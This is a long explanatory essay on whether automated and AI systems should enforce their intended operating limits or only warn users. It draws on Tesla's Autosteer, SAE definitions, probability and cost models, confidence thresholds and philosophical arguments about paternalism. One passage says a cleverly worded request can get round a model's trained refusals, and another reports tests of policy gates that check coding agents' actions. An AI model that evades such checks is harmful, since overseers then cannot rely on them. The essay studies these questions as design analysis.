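# Should AI systems enforce their own limits or only warn the user?

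## Intended limits and the ways a system can hold to them

Companies build and test an AI system for certain conditions, but people also use it in others. Drivers turn on a motorway steering aid in a village, a clinic runs a child's scan through software that its maker tested on adults, and customers ask a shop's chatbot about their medication. The maker can build the system to enforce its own limits, so that it does not work outside the intended conditions, or have it warn users and let them decide. Many designs fall in between. Designers faced this choice before modern AI, and much of the evidence on it comes from cockpits, hospital software and cars.

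Tesla's Autosteer keeps a car in its lane while a cruise control manages the speed. The two are the main parts of the package that Tesla has sold as Autopilot. In *Limitations and Warnings*, a page of the Model 3 owner's manual, Tesla writes that Autosteer "is intended for use on controlled-access highways with a fully attentive driver". Traffic can join and leave such a highway only by ramps. The Florida road where a fatal crash happened in 2019 was not a controlled-access highway, because although it had a median, it also had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020). Autosteer nevertheless engages on roads like this one and on residential streets.

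The NTSB has asked carmakers to build in safeguards that confine driver assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla told the board that such limits do not apply to driver assistance "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", as the NTSB (2021) reported in a letter to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. So Tesla treats the restriction as advice to the driver. In the same letter, the board pointed out that cars with these systems can already identify the type of road they are on. Its request was still open in April 2026, when the NTSB last updated its public page, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*.

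### The operating envelope

A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions, tasks and users for which its maker designed and tested it. Out-of-scope use is any use outside the envelope. The standard term for a driving system's envelope is the operational design domain (ODD), defined in *J3016* (2021), the vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering society SAE International. An ODD can include road type, weather, time of day, geography, speed and traffic. One of the society's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Each driving feature has a single ODD made up of many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them meet the criteria at once. Using a fair-weather feature in thick fog is therefore out of scope, even on a motorway that meets every other criterion.

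The maker sets this boundary. SAE International notes that an ODD may reflect business considerations, such as revenue potential, as well as safety. The case for enforcing a limit is presumably weaker when the limit reflects a commercial decision than when it marks the edge of what the maker has tested.

The same standard partly supports each side in the dispute between Tesla and the NTSB. SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Autopilot is at Level 2, where the system handles steering and speed together while the driver supervises. SAE lists the ODD at this level as limited, so Tesla is wrong that the concept doesn't apply. But SAE also says the Level 2 driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on. The definitions include a system that monitors its ODD and prevents its own use outside it only from Level 3, where the system does all the driving and a person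 takes over on request. SAE also describes the document as a set of definitions that imposes no requirements, so a carmaker can follow it exactly and still let Autosteer run on a farm road.

The envelope has different names in other fields. A medical device has an intended use, the purpose its maker states for it, such as finding signs of stroke on adult brain scans. A chatbot has an assigned task, such as answering questions about orders and returns, which the business that deploys it usually writes into its instructions. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions such as editing files or sending email, has granted permissions.

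Permissions fit the definition less neatly than the others. They record what someone has allowed the agent to do, which may be far more than its maker tested, and often the agent, rather than the user, oversteps them. Still, they are the closest thing most agents have to a boundary that software can check.

People use systems outside their intended limits for different reasons, and the word "misuse" obscures the differences. According to the NTSB's letter, NHTSA reserves the word for an operator who knows and understands a system's limits and deliberately acts against them. A driver who uses Autosteer on a country road without ever having opened the manual is using it out of scope, but is not misusing it in that sense. Foreseeable misuse is broader. It covers any use that goes against the instructions and that the maker could reasonably have expected, whether or not the user had read the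 instructions. NHTSA's guidance tells makers to account for it.

### From a notice to a hard limit

The table lists the main designs in order of force. In each row a driver presses the Autosteer button on a road with driveways.

| Design | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Notice in the manual | Autosteer engages. The restriction is on a page that the driver may never have opened. |
| Warning at the time of use | Autosteer engages, and the screen shows a message that it is not meant for this road. |
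| Required confirmation | The message appears first. Autosteer engages once the driver touches "Yes". |
| Soft limit | Autosteer engages with a low speed cap. To go faster, the driver has to keep a foot on the accelerator. |
| Temporary lockout | After the driver has ignored several messages, Autosteer stays off for the rest of the trip. |
| Hard limit | Autosteer does not engage on this road, whatever the driver presses. |

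A warning tells the user about a limit and leaves the choice to them. A soft limit is a barrier that the user can override with effort, a stated reason or a confirmation. Requiring only a confirmation is the mildest form. A hard limit is a barrier that the user cannot override at the moment of use. A lockout is a hard limit that expires. Hospital studies call a hard limit a hard stop, and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, speak of hard protection. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) uses "hard protection" for control that the driver cannot override and "soft protection" for control that the driver can. He adds that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, even though it may not fully prevent their errors.

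Real products mix these designs, and the *Autosteer* page of Tesla's Model S manual describes nearly all of them in one car. A driver enabling Autosteer for the first time has to read a pop-up window and touch "Yes". On a road that is residential, has no centre divider or does not have controlled access, the car displays a message and caps the cruising speed at 5 mph above the speed limit, but the driver can exceed the cap by pressing the accelerator. Autosteer cancels above 85 mph and is unavailable when the headlights are off. A driver who keeps ignoring prompts to hold the wheel or pay attention loses Autosteer for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a strikeout. Five strikeouts suspend Autosteer for a week, though Tesla removes one strikeout after three and a half days without another.

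Tesla uses hard limits for speed, lighting and inattention, but only a message and a soft cap for use on the wrong road. Navigate on Autosteer, an add-on that changes lanes and takes exits automatically, switches off when the car leaves a controlled-access highway, while according to the same page Autosteer stays on. The car can therefore detect the boundary set in the manual, but Tesla has chosen to enforce it for Navigate on Autosteer and not for Autosteer itself.

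The effect of the milder designs depends on how people respond to them. The heeding rate is the share of warnings after which the user stops or changes course. Habituation, the decline in attention to a warning that people see often, tends to lower it. Both matter a great deal for AI agents, whose most common safeguard is the approval prompt, which asks the user's permission before the agent takes an action. The approval prompt is a required confirmation, as the table uses the term, but a user may see it many times during one task, whereas a Tesla owner sees the Autosteer pop-up once.

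### What a limit stops, who can lift it and where it sits

Arguments about blocking often go wrong because people have different kinds of block in mind. One difference is whether the system withholds its own service or stops something the person is doing. If Autosteer does not engage, the driver can still drive the same road by hand. Intelligent speed assistance compares a car's speed with the posted limit. The NTSB describes some versions that only warn and others that limit acceleration. The second kind counteracts the driver's use of the accelerator. In Inagaki's terms, the system takes authority from the driver, either to do something the driver failed to do, such as braking, or to prevent something the driver is doing. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. Objections to it are much stronger against a speed limiter than against an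 Autosteer that stays off.

Withholding a service can also prevent the user from acting. When a hospital's ordering software rejects a prescription, it withholds a service, but if the pharmacy accepts only electronic orders, it has in effect stopped the doctor from prescribing. Timing also matters, since withholding a service before a trip is different from withdrawing it at 65 mph. Under safety guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must detect that its operating conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, by handing control back to a driver or in some other way. According to SAE International, a Level 3 system alerts the person and disengages only after an appropriate interval. A Level 4 system, which needs no one ready to take over, brings the car to a stable stop if nobody resumes driving, and may delay a user's request to switch it off. Enforcing a hard limit without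 some such plan could be more dangerous than allowing the use it prevents.

It also matters who can lift the limit. A hard limit is defined only by what the user can do at the moment of use, and other people may well be able to lift it. The driver can override Tesla's speed cap with the accelerator. In a company that runs AI agents, an administrator may decide which commands an agent can run without asking, so the administrator can change a limit that an employee cannot. The maker can usually change a limit with a software update. A few systems have limits that nobody can ordinarily lift. For example, an airport shuttle on a fixed, fenced track cannot leave its operating envelope without construction work. Deciding whether a system should block an action therefore also requires specifying whom it should block and who hears appeals.

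Systems also differ in where the limit sits, which matters most for language models. Suppose a business wants its assistant never to delete customer records. It can rely on the model's training, which makes the model likely to decline such requests. It can add a separate program that inspects each proposed action and stops deletions. Or it can set up the surrounding software so that the assistant's account has no permission to delete anything. A trained model can take context into account, but it only tends to decline, and a cleverly worded request may get round its training. A separate check can stop a deletion even when the model proposes one, though it can misclassify actions. Withholding permission works however persuasive the request is, but it also blocks deletions that customers have legitimately requested. Hardware can impose the same kind of limit, as a mechanical speed governor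 does in a lorry.

### Detectors and their two errors

A notice in the manual and a missing access right both work the same way wherever the car is. Any limit that depends on circumstances needs a way to detect whether the current use is within the intended limits. This applies to a warning that appears only on the wrong roads as much as to a block.

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false block occurs when a hard limit stops an acceptable use, as when Autosteer stays off on a suitable new motorway because the map does not yet include it. A missed case occurs when the system fails to detect an out-of-scope or dangerous use, as when roadworks have opened a crossing in a road that the map shows as a controlled-access highway. Inagaki points out that an assistance system can misjudge a situation, which is one reason to leave the final say with the driver. Tesla acknowledges both kinds of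 error in a related feature, its cruise control, which may fail to detect objects in the road and may also slow down for objects that do not exist.

With a given detector, a maker can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting more missed detections, and vice versa. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature that requires visible lane markings and reaches a short stretch where they have faded. The feature continues, using its map and the vehicle ahead, and asks the driver to take over only if the markings stay hidden for longer. A stricter rule would return control to the driver whenever the markings faded, while a looser one would leave the car steering without enough information for longer.

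Missing a case is equally bad whether the system warns or blocks, since the user gets neither a message nor a barrier. A false alarm does more harm when the system blocks, because it prevents a legitimate use entirely. A mistaken warning takes a moment of the user's attention and makes them somewhat more likely to ignore later warnings.

Some limits are much easier to detect than others. A car can identify the road type mostly by looking it up on a map. But Tesla also tells drivers not to use Autosteer in construction zones or where cyclists or pedestrians may be present. It warns that Autosteer is particularly unlikely to work as intended on hills, at toll booths, in strong sunlight and where lane markings are worn, among other conditions, and that many unforeseen circumstances can impair it. No detector can enforce a limit that nobody has written down, so even a car that kept to every stated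 restriction would sometimes meet conditions it couldn't handle. That is a fair reason not to rely on hard limits alone, but not a good reason to leave the road-type limit unenforced, since the car can already identify the road type.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives some official backing to the idea that a system should keep to its intended limits. It proposes a "knowledge limits" principle, under which a system runs only in the conditions its designers built it for, and only if its confidence in the output is high enough. The report's example is software that identifies bird species. If someone submits a picture of an apple, the query is outside the software's domain, and it should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is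 too blurry, the software's confidence falls below a set threshold, and it should report that the image is too poor to identify the species. The two cases need different detectors, because a classifier can be quite confident about an input unlike anything it was built for.

Phillips and colleagues address the principle only to systems that are meant to explain their outputs, and they write that their principles do not pertain to a system's usage during deployment. Their wording also varies on the point at issue between Tesla and the NTSB. In the formal statement, the system operates only within its design conditions, but in the introduction it "should indicate when it is operating outside its designed conditions", which assumes that it is still running. They may have meant nothing by the difference, but a developer would build a hard limit by following the formal statement and a warning by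 following the introduction.

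## Probability models: when blocking does better than warning

When a detector flags a dangerous use, the system can warn the user or block the use. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared the two with a probability model of driver assistance. They argue against always giving the human final authority over the automation, a common principle of human-centred engineering, because people do not always respond to warnings and need time to act when they do. Their model covers a driver who fails to brake and one who is about to make a dangerous lane change.

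### Late braking

In the braking case, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver, perhaps distracted, does nothing. The computer makes two checks, either of which can go wrong. It first classifies the traffic situation as safe or unsafe, and checks whether the driver is braking only if it classified the situation as unsafe. If the driver is not braking, the computer either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself.

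Suppose that the situation really is unsafe and the driver really is not braking. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, recognises that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two checks fail independently of each other, so the probabilities multiply:

P(warning prevents accident) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver responds)

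Automatic braking doesn't need the driver, so the last factor drops out:

P(automatic braking prevents accident) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised)

The paper has no numerical example, so these figures are illustrative. If the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 98% of cases where the driver fails to act, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time, the warning prevents about 65% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents about 93%.

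A false alarm occurs when the road is safe, the driver is rightly not braking, and the computer misclassifies the situation. Its probability is the same whether the system warns or brakes, but the consequences differ. A needless warning annoys the driver and may lead to distrust of the system, while needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer can also fail to detect that the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan consider that error rare, since a car can easily sense its own brakes, and fairly harmless, since the automatic braking only adds to the driver's.

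### Changing lanes

In the lane-change case, the checks come in the opposite order. The computer first infers that the driver intends to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. It then checks whether a faster vehicle is approaching from behind in the next lane. Here the paper compares three designs: a warning, a soft limit that makes the steering wheel stiffer, and a hard limit that makes the car ignore the driver's steering for a while.

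In the table, *a* is the probability that the computer recognises the intended lane change and *u* the probability that it recognises the danger.

| Design | Probability of preventing the accident | Effect of a false alarm on a driver who could safely change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | a × u × P(driver gives up after the warning) | The driver is annoyed and can ignore it. |
| Soft limit | a × u × P(driver gives up on feeling the stiff wheel) | The driver has to turn the wheel harder. |
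| Hard limit | a × u | The driver loses the chance to change lanes. |

In this model, the hard limit always prevents at least as many accidents as either of the other two designs, because their probabilities of preventing an accident are the same detection probability multiplied by a number that cannot exceed one. A poor detector lowers all three probabilities in the same proportion, so it does not change the ranking. The model does not rank the soft limit against the warning, because that depends on whether more drivers give up when the steering wheel stiffens or when they are warned.

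These probabilities apply only to situations in which the driver is about to cause an accident. They exclude crashes that the system itself causes, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. A hard limit could therefore prevent the most driver errors without leading to the fewest accidents overall. The model also assumes that an intervention works whenever the computer triggers it.

All three designs have the same probability of a false alarm, which is *a* times the chance of mistaking a safe situation for an unsafe one. A false alarm does the most harm under the hard limit because the driver cannot override the limit.

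Blocking can do better than warning when another vehicle is approaching and the computer wrongly infers that the driver wants to change lanes. A warning then annoys the driver for no reason, while a silent soft or hard limit probably goes unnoticed, because the driver would feel it only on turning the wheel. This error may be fairly common, since the computer has to guess the driver's intention early.

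False alarms are also hard to get rid of. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed cases, and that no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk. The computer could make fewer errors by waiting for more evidence, but drivers would then have less time to respond to a warning. A hard limit needs no response from the driver, so it can act later and on better evidence. The formulas leave out this advantage because they assume that every design uses the same detector.

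Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that such accidents cannot be avoided without letting the machine take over. They add, however, that drivers in a simulator accepted automatic braking much better than the hard limit on lane changes.

### Adding costs

Their paper gives probabilities and no costs, so it cannot show when the extra accidents that a hard limit prevents are worth its false blocks. There was already a method for this. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, from the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, the costs of those errors and how often failures occur. The same approach yields an extension of the 2012 model. It is elementary algebra, and Inagaki and Sheridan did not make it themselves. It needs seven quantities:

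- p, the chance that a use is unsafe
- d, the detection rate, or share of unsafe uses that the system flags
- f, the false-alarm rate, or share of acceptable uses that it flags
- h, the heeding rate for true warnings
- k, the heeding rate for false warnings
- L, the harm of an unsafe use
- B, the loss from blocking a good one

Missed cases do the same harm under both designs, so they drop out of the comparison. Among the unsafe uses that the system flags, a warning lets through those where the user ignores it. Choosing to warn therefore costs p·d·(1−h)·L per use. Among the acceptable uses that it flags, a block stops all of them and a warning stops only those where the user heeds it. Choosing to block therefore costs (1−p)·f·(1−k)·B. Blocking is better when

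p·d·(1−h)·L > (1−p)·f·(1−k)·B

Suppose one use in a hundred is unsafe, and the system flags 90% of unsafe uses and 5% of acceptable ones (p = 0.01, d = 0.9, f = 0.05). Out of 10,000 uses, 100 are unsafe, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 acceptable uses. That makes 5.5 false alarms for every correct flag, although the system classifies about 95% of all uses correctly.

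If users heed true and false warnings equally, blocking does better than warning once L is more than 5.5 times B. This threshold is the same however often users heed warnings, unless they heed every one, in which case a warning has the same effect as a block. When users heed half of all warnings, a block stops 45 more unsafe uses than a warning would, and about 248 more acceptable ones. When they heed a tenth, the figures are 81 and about 446, which gives the same ratio of 5.5.

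Now suppose users heed 90% of true warnings and only 20% of false ones. They ignore nine of the 90 true warnings, so a block would stop nine more unsafe uses. It would also stop the 396 acceptable uses that users would have continued after a false warning. Blocking therefore does better than warning only if L is more than 44 times B.

A maker could also leave the use unrestricted. A warning does better than no limit when p·d·h·L is greater than (1−p)·f·k·B, which gives a second threshold.

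| Heeding rates | A warning beats no limit when L/B is above | A block beats a warning when L/B is above |
|---|---|---|
| h and k equal | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| h = 0.6, k = 0.4 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| h = 0.9, k = 0.2 | 1.2 | 44 |

When users heed true and false warnings equally often, a warning is never the best choice, because it works like a block on a random portion of the flagged uses. Having no limit is better if L is less than 5.5 times B, and blocking is better if L is more. A warning is worth having when users can tell true warnings from false ones, because they then act as a second detector.

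How well users can judge a warning depends largely on what they can check. A driver warned about the next lane can look over their shoulder. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a car that warns of an obstacle ahead on a dark night, when the driver may be unable to find out why the car gave the warning. In that case h and k are probably close together, and the argument for only warning is weak.

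L and B are easy to misestimate in this condition. L is the average harm over all unsafe uses, most of which end without an accident. If one unsafe trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, L is a ten-thousandth of the harm of a crash. B is usually small for a driver who can steer by hand instead, but it could be as large as L for a doctor whose urgent prescription the software rejects.

The quality of the detector can matter more than the users' judgement. Suppose unsuitable roads again make up one use in a hundred, and a car that looks up the road type on a map flags 99% of unsuitable roads and only 0.1% of suitable ones. It raises one false alarm for every ten true ones. Even if users heed 90% of true warnings and 20% of false ones, blocking does better than warning once L is more than 0.8 times B. These figures are made up, but they show why blocking is much better suited to limits a machine can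 detect easily than to those it has to guess at.

### Different answers for different moments

A maker can choose different designs for different situations. Inagaki's 2000 model of an alarm that reports an engine failure during take-off does include losses. When an engine fails, pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, called V1, and otherwise continue. The alarm may be false, and the pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or hesitate. A wrong or late decision can lead to an unnecessary stop, a runway overrun, or a take-off that ends in an emergency landing.

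When the alarm comes well below V1, the expected loss is lowest with the pilot in charge, even allowing for the pilot's delays and mistakes. When it comes so late that neither the pilot nor the automation could begin to stop before V1, the expected loss is lowest with the automation in charge. In between, either may do better, depending on the model's parameters. Inagaki also found that the automation would lose its advantage in the late phase if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of only reporting the failure, so a clearer warning can sometimes make a block unnecessary.

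The choice can also depend on how sure the system is. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that reads an email and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting. LookOut does nothing if the probability is low, opens the calendar if it is high, and asks the user if it is in between. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one, so it has the highest expected value only in the middle range.

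To apply the same reasoning to limits, suppose L is 20 times B and users heed 90% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. Under the cost condition for a single use, the best response is no limit when the chance that the use is unsafe is below about 1%, a warning between 1% and 29%, and a block above 29%. This assumes that the heeding rates are the same at every level of confidence. A system with only one response for all flagged uses would have to warn even when it was nearly certain that a use was unsafe, because the ratio of L to B is 20, below the threshold of 44.

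### How far the assumptions hold

Inagaki and Sheridan's ranking holds even if the errors are not independent. If heavy rain disrupted both of the computer's checks at once, the probability of detection would no longer be a simple product. But a warning's chance of success would still be that probability multiplied by the driver's chance of responding, whereas a hard limit does not depend on the driver's response.

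Whether errors are independent has more effect on the number of false alarms when a system runs many checks at once. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models that check each action a coding agent proposes against rules, such as one on permanently deleting data. (Beno's company makes such a gate, and the 2,643 test actions were synthetic.) With one-sentence rules, a leading model detected 89.3% of the hazards and wrongly applied a rule in 2.49% of the cases where it did not fit. But the model checked every action against 23 rules, and it wrongly applied at least one of them to 30.6% of the harmless actions. Independent errors at the same rate would have affected about 44%, so the errors probably cluster on certain actions. When a system checks many rules, a false-alarm rate that looks small for one rule can still be far too high for a hard limit.

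Beno then added examples and counterexamples to each rule. Detection rose to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions interrupted fell to 4.8%. Suppose that one action in a hundred is hazardous, that users heed true and false warnings equally, and that the share of hazardous actions caught rose from about 95% to about 99%, which fits Beno's range for the leading models. The ratio of L to B at which blocking becomes better than warning then falls from about 32 to about 5. Clearer rules can apparently shift the answer as much as a change in users' behaviour can.

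The least realistic assumption is that users heed warnings at fixed rates. In the worked example 85% of the alarms are false, so users would probably get used to them and heed both true and false warnings less often. If they heeded 50% of true warnings instead of 90%, and 5% of false ones instead of 20%, the threshold for blocking would fall from 44 to about 10. The rates also depend on how much time users have to respond. According to Inagaki, a collision alert in an airliner comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilots should respond within five seconds. A car may give its driver only a few seconds in total, so even a willing driver can fail to heed the warning. Makers would have to measure these rates for each product, as researchers have begun to do for the approval prompts of AI agents.

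Warnings also take up time. Suppose that the time lost to each one is worth a tenth of B to the user. In the example with 585 alarms, that lowers the threshold from 44 to 37.5, a modest change. For an agent that asks for permission dozens of times in one task, the lost time could well determine whether blocking does better than warning. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when an agent should stop for the user's confirmation and counts time as the only loss. It suggests that future work also consider mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

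People also adapt to a limit, which affects the missed cases that dropped out of the comparison. Inagaki reports an experiment in which drivers received a correct alert seven times in a row when the car ahead braked too hard for their cruise control. When the next alert failed to come, they reacted significantly later because they had come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety.

Blocks may well make people less attentive too. Japanese regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention if cars braked automatically. Inagaki thought this fear was exaggerated for emergency braking, because it operates so rarely that drivers seldom see it work, and so briefly that they gain nothing by relying on it. His argument is weaker for limits that people meet every day. If Autosteer engaged only on roads that its map marked as suitable, drivers would have good reason to conclude that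 any road where it engaged was suitable, and they would be less prepared when the map was wrong.

Even the ranking that looked certain can reverse if users switch the system off. A hard limit prevents no accidents for drivers who have disabled it, so if more than 10% did so, a warning that stayed on for everyone and that 90% heeded would prevent more accidents. Blocked users may also do something more harmful instead. The benefit of a block is L minus the harm of whatever the person does instead, and someone who cannot get an answer from a cautious chatbot may ask a less cautious one.

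### Confidence thresholds as detectors

A car can get its d and f from cameras and maps. Language models and image classifiers often have no such outside source, so developers use the model's own confidence. In selective prediction, the system computes an answer and a confidence score, and withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for trading the loss from errors against the loss from rejecting an input.

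Here an "unsafe use" is a question that the model would get wrong. The detection rate d is the share of wrong answers that the system withholds, and f is the share of correct answers that it withholds. Raising the threshold raises both. For chatbots that should keep to an assigned task, *OffTopicEval* (2025) measures the corresponding rates by recording how often they refuse out-of-scope questions and how often they accept in-scope ones.

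The threshold also implies a ratio between the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a correct one. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used a scoring rule that makes this ratio explicit. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and declining scores zero. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 85%. This amounts to setting L at nearly six times B.

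The rule was tested on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with a second component trained to estimate whether each answer was correct. On trivia questions, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the share of questions answered from about 41% to 21%, and the error rate among those answers from 16.2% to 11.3%.

The trade-off between d and f depends on how well the scores rank the inputs. If a classifier is right on 80% of its inputs and scores every correct answer above every error, the system can answer exactly those 80% and withhold the rest, so that d is 1 and f is 0. Real scores rank some errors above some correct answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that calibration, the usual remedy, does little about this. Calibration adjusts the scores so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. This helps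 a maker decide where to put the threshold, but it leaves the inputs in nearly the same order, so d barely improves for any given f. Methods that change the order, such as averaging several separately trained models, do help.

A model's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Rabanser and Papernot found that as they corrupted images more severely, the accuracy of the answers their classifiers gave fell further below what a perfect ranking would allow. They found a similar gap when they tested a cancer detector on data from a different hospital. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that withholding the least confident 10% of predictions from models that interpret satellite images improved accuracy less and less as conditions changed, and reduced it for the most overconfident models. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that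 removing two-thirds of a video's frames changed the confidence of Google's Gemini only modestly.

Terven and colleagues saw the same problem with text. They set up their system on trivia questions, then gave it questions from another collection without adjusting it. At a threshold of 0.65, fewer than 35% of its answers should have been wrong, but automatic grading marked 45.7% as wrong. Some of those were correct answers in different words. Even after a partial correction for this, the scores did not show that answering was better than declining every question.

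This is a problem for a maker who wants to enforce an operating envelope, because out-of-scope inputs are often unlike those the maker tested. Suppose d fell from 90% to 50% in the worked example. The system would miss 50 of the 100 unsafe uses, whether it warned or blocked. If users heed 90% of true warnings, blocking would stop only five more unsafe uses than warning. A separate check on the input, such as the car's map or a test of whether a picture shows a bird at all, could help much more.

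## Moral arguments: autonomy, consent and harm to others

The comparison of losses treats a false block as a loss like any other, so a large enough harm always outweighs it. Many philosophers would object that stopping a competent adult from taking a risk can be wrong even when it does more good than harm. The debate usually starts from an example in the last chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill writes, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the harm is only possible, Mill argues, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed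 to think properly.

### The bridge and three users

Mill's answer depends on whether the man knows about the danger, whether there is time to warn him and how certain the harm is. Mill also assumes that only the man is at risk. The table applies these conditions to three users.

| | Driver pressing the Autosteer button on a road with driveways | Doctor whose prescription the software flags | Adult asking a shop's chatbot about medication |
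|---|---|---|---|
| Do they know of the danger? | Perhaps not, if they never opened the manual | They know the drug, but may have missed that the patient takes another that reacts with it | They may not realise that nobody tested the chatbot on medical questions |
| Is there time to warn them? | Yes, before the system engages. Hardly any once a car pulls out | Nearly always | Yes, along with the answer |
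| How certain is the harm? | Very unlikely on any one trip | Anything from slight to nearly certain | Low for most questions, high for a few |
| Who bears the risk? | The driver, any passengers and other people on the road | The patient | Mostly the user, or someone they are caring for |

In most of these cases there is time to warn and the harm is uncertain, so Mill's rule would favour a warning if the risk were the user's own. Only the chatbot user comes close to bearing all the risk. The driver endangers other people, and the doctor isn't risking their own life at all, so Mill's argument protects these two much less than it first seems to. That doesn't mean a maker should block them, since Mill also says that harm to others doesn't always justify interfering.

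Mill's reasoning about the man on the bridge supports a hard limit much more clearly when there is no time to warn the user. Automatic emergency braking resembles seizing the man, because it acts when a warning would come too late. When Autosteer does not engage on a farm road, the limit applies before the trip, when there is plenty of time to explain.

His distinction between certainty and mere danger is too crude for a machine that estimates probabilities. Taken literally, it would require a car that estimated a 95% chance of a crash to warn the driver and never block the action, which few people would accept.

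### The case for warnings

The moral argument for warning the user runs roughly as follows:

1. Competent adults may take risks with their own lives.
2. The user knows things about the situation that the maker does not.
3. A warning passes on what the maker knows and leaves the choice with the user, while a hard limit removes the choice.
4. So the maker should warn and not block.

**Competent adults may take risks with their own lives.** The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended this as a right of personal sovereignty. He argued that even a reckless person's life is their own, so the decision about what to do with it must be theirs. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) stresses that sovereignty, on this view, is "an all or nothing concept", so even slight coercion to prevent great harm would violate it.

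Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), replies that any right can be infringed slightly or gravely. The right to property, for example, covers a spare shirt button as well as a house. A seat belt rule and a theocracy that dictates every important choice both interfere with self-determination, but to very different degrees. When the harm is enormous and the interference slight, Arneson thinks it is fanatical to insist on the right. This seems correct, and it matters here because limits on AI systems differ so much in what they take away from users.

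In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin contrasts seat belts, which hardly affect driving, with a ban on mountaineering, which would take away something that may be central to a person's life and identity. Steering assistance on country lanes probably takes nothing that important from anyone, but a chatbot that will not discuss stopping treatment with a dying patient may be closer to the ban on mountaineering.

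Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2012) that respect for autonomy rests on a mistaken belief that people reason well about their own lives, when psychology has shown that they often don't. If a man were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, she would tell him, and grab his arm if he didn't believe her. She thinks many ordinary choices are essentially the same. About 20% of American adults smoked when she was writing, although smokers had heard the facts. Conly says people often "sort of know" about a danger without appreciating it, and she finds no clear boundary between an informed choice and an uninformed one. She would decide each case by whether interfering does more good than harm, and would ban cigarettes.

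Her point about appreciating a danger applies well to warnings. A driver who read that Autosteer is meant for controlled-access highways, and then used it on a farm road 500 times without trouble, still knows what the warning said but probably no longer appreciates the danger.

Her conclusion is harder to apply to companies that make products. Conly wants people to reach their own goals, but a maker may not know what those are. A review of *Against Autonomy* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, apparently by Dworkin, lists people who knowingly put something else above their health, such as cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility. Conly also gives the power to coerce to an elected government, and denies that shared weaknesses in reasoning entitle one group to rule over others. Carmakers and AI companies are not elected, and their staff have the same weaknesses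 as their customers, as well as a financial interest in the result.

**The user knows things the maker does not.** Mill thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. This is usually true of a user's purposes. The driver knows why the trip matters, and the doctor knows that the patient has already taken the two drugs together without harm. But users don't know the system itself better than its maker does. A driver, for example, has no good way to learn how often Autosteer misses crossing traffic.

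The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines a weak paternalist as someone willing to interfere with the means people choose, if those means would defeat their own ends, but not with the ends themselves. Most limits in an operating envelope concern means. For example, a driver wants to get home alive, and whether Autosteer is a good way to do so on a particular road is a factual question that its maker can answer better than the driver can.

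The maker and the user each have part of the information needed for the decision. A warning gives the user the maker's part, and an override that prompts for a reason can give the system the user's part. A hard limit without an override does neither. In the cost model, a warning was the best choice only when users could tell true warnings from false ones, and the moral argument for warnings is also weaker when they can't. If the driver on the dark road has no way to check the warning, leaving the decision to them respects their right to choose but makes little use of their judgement.

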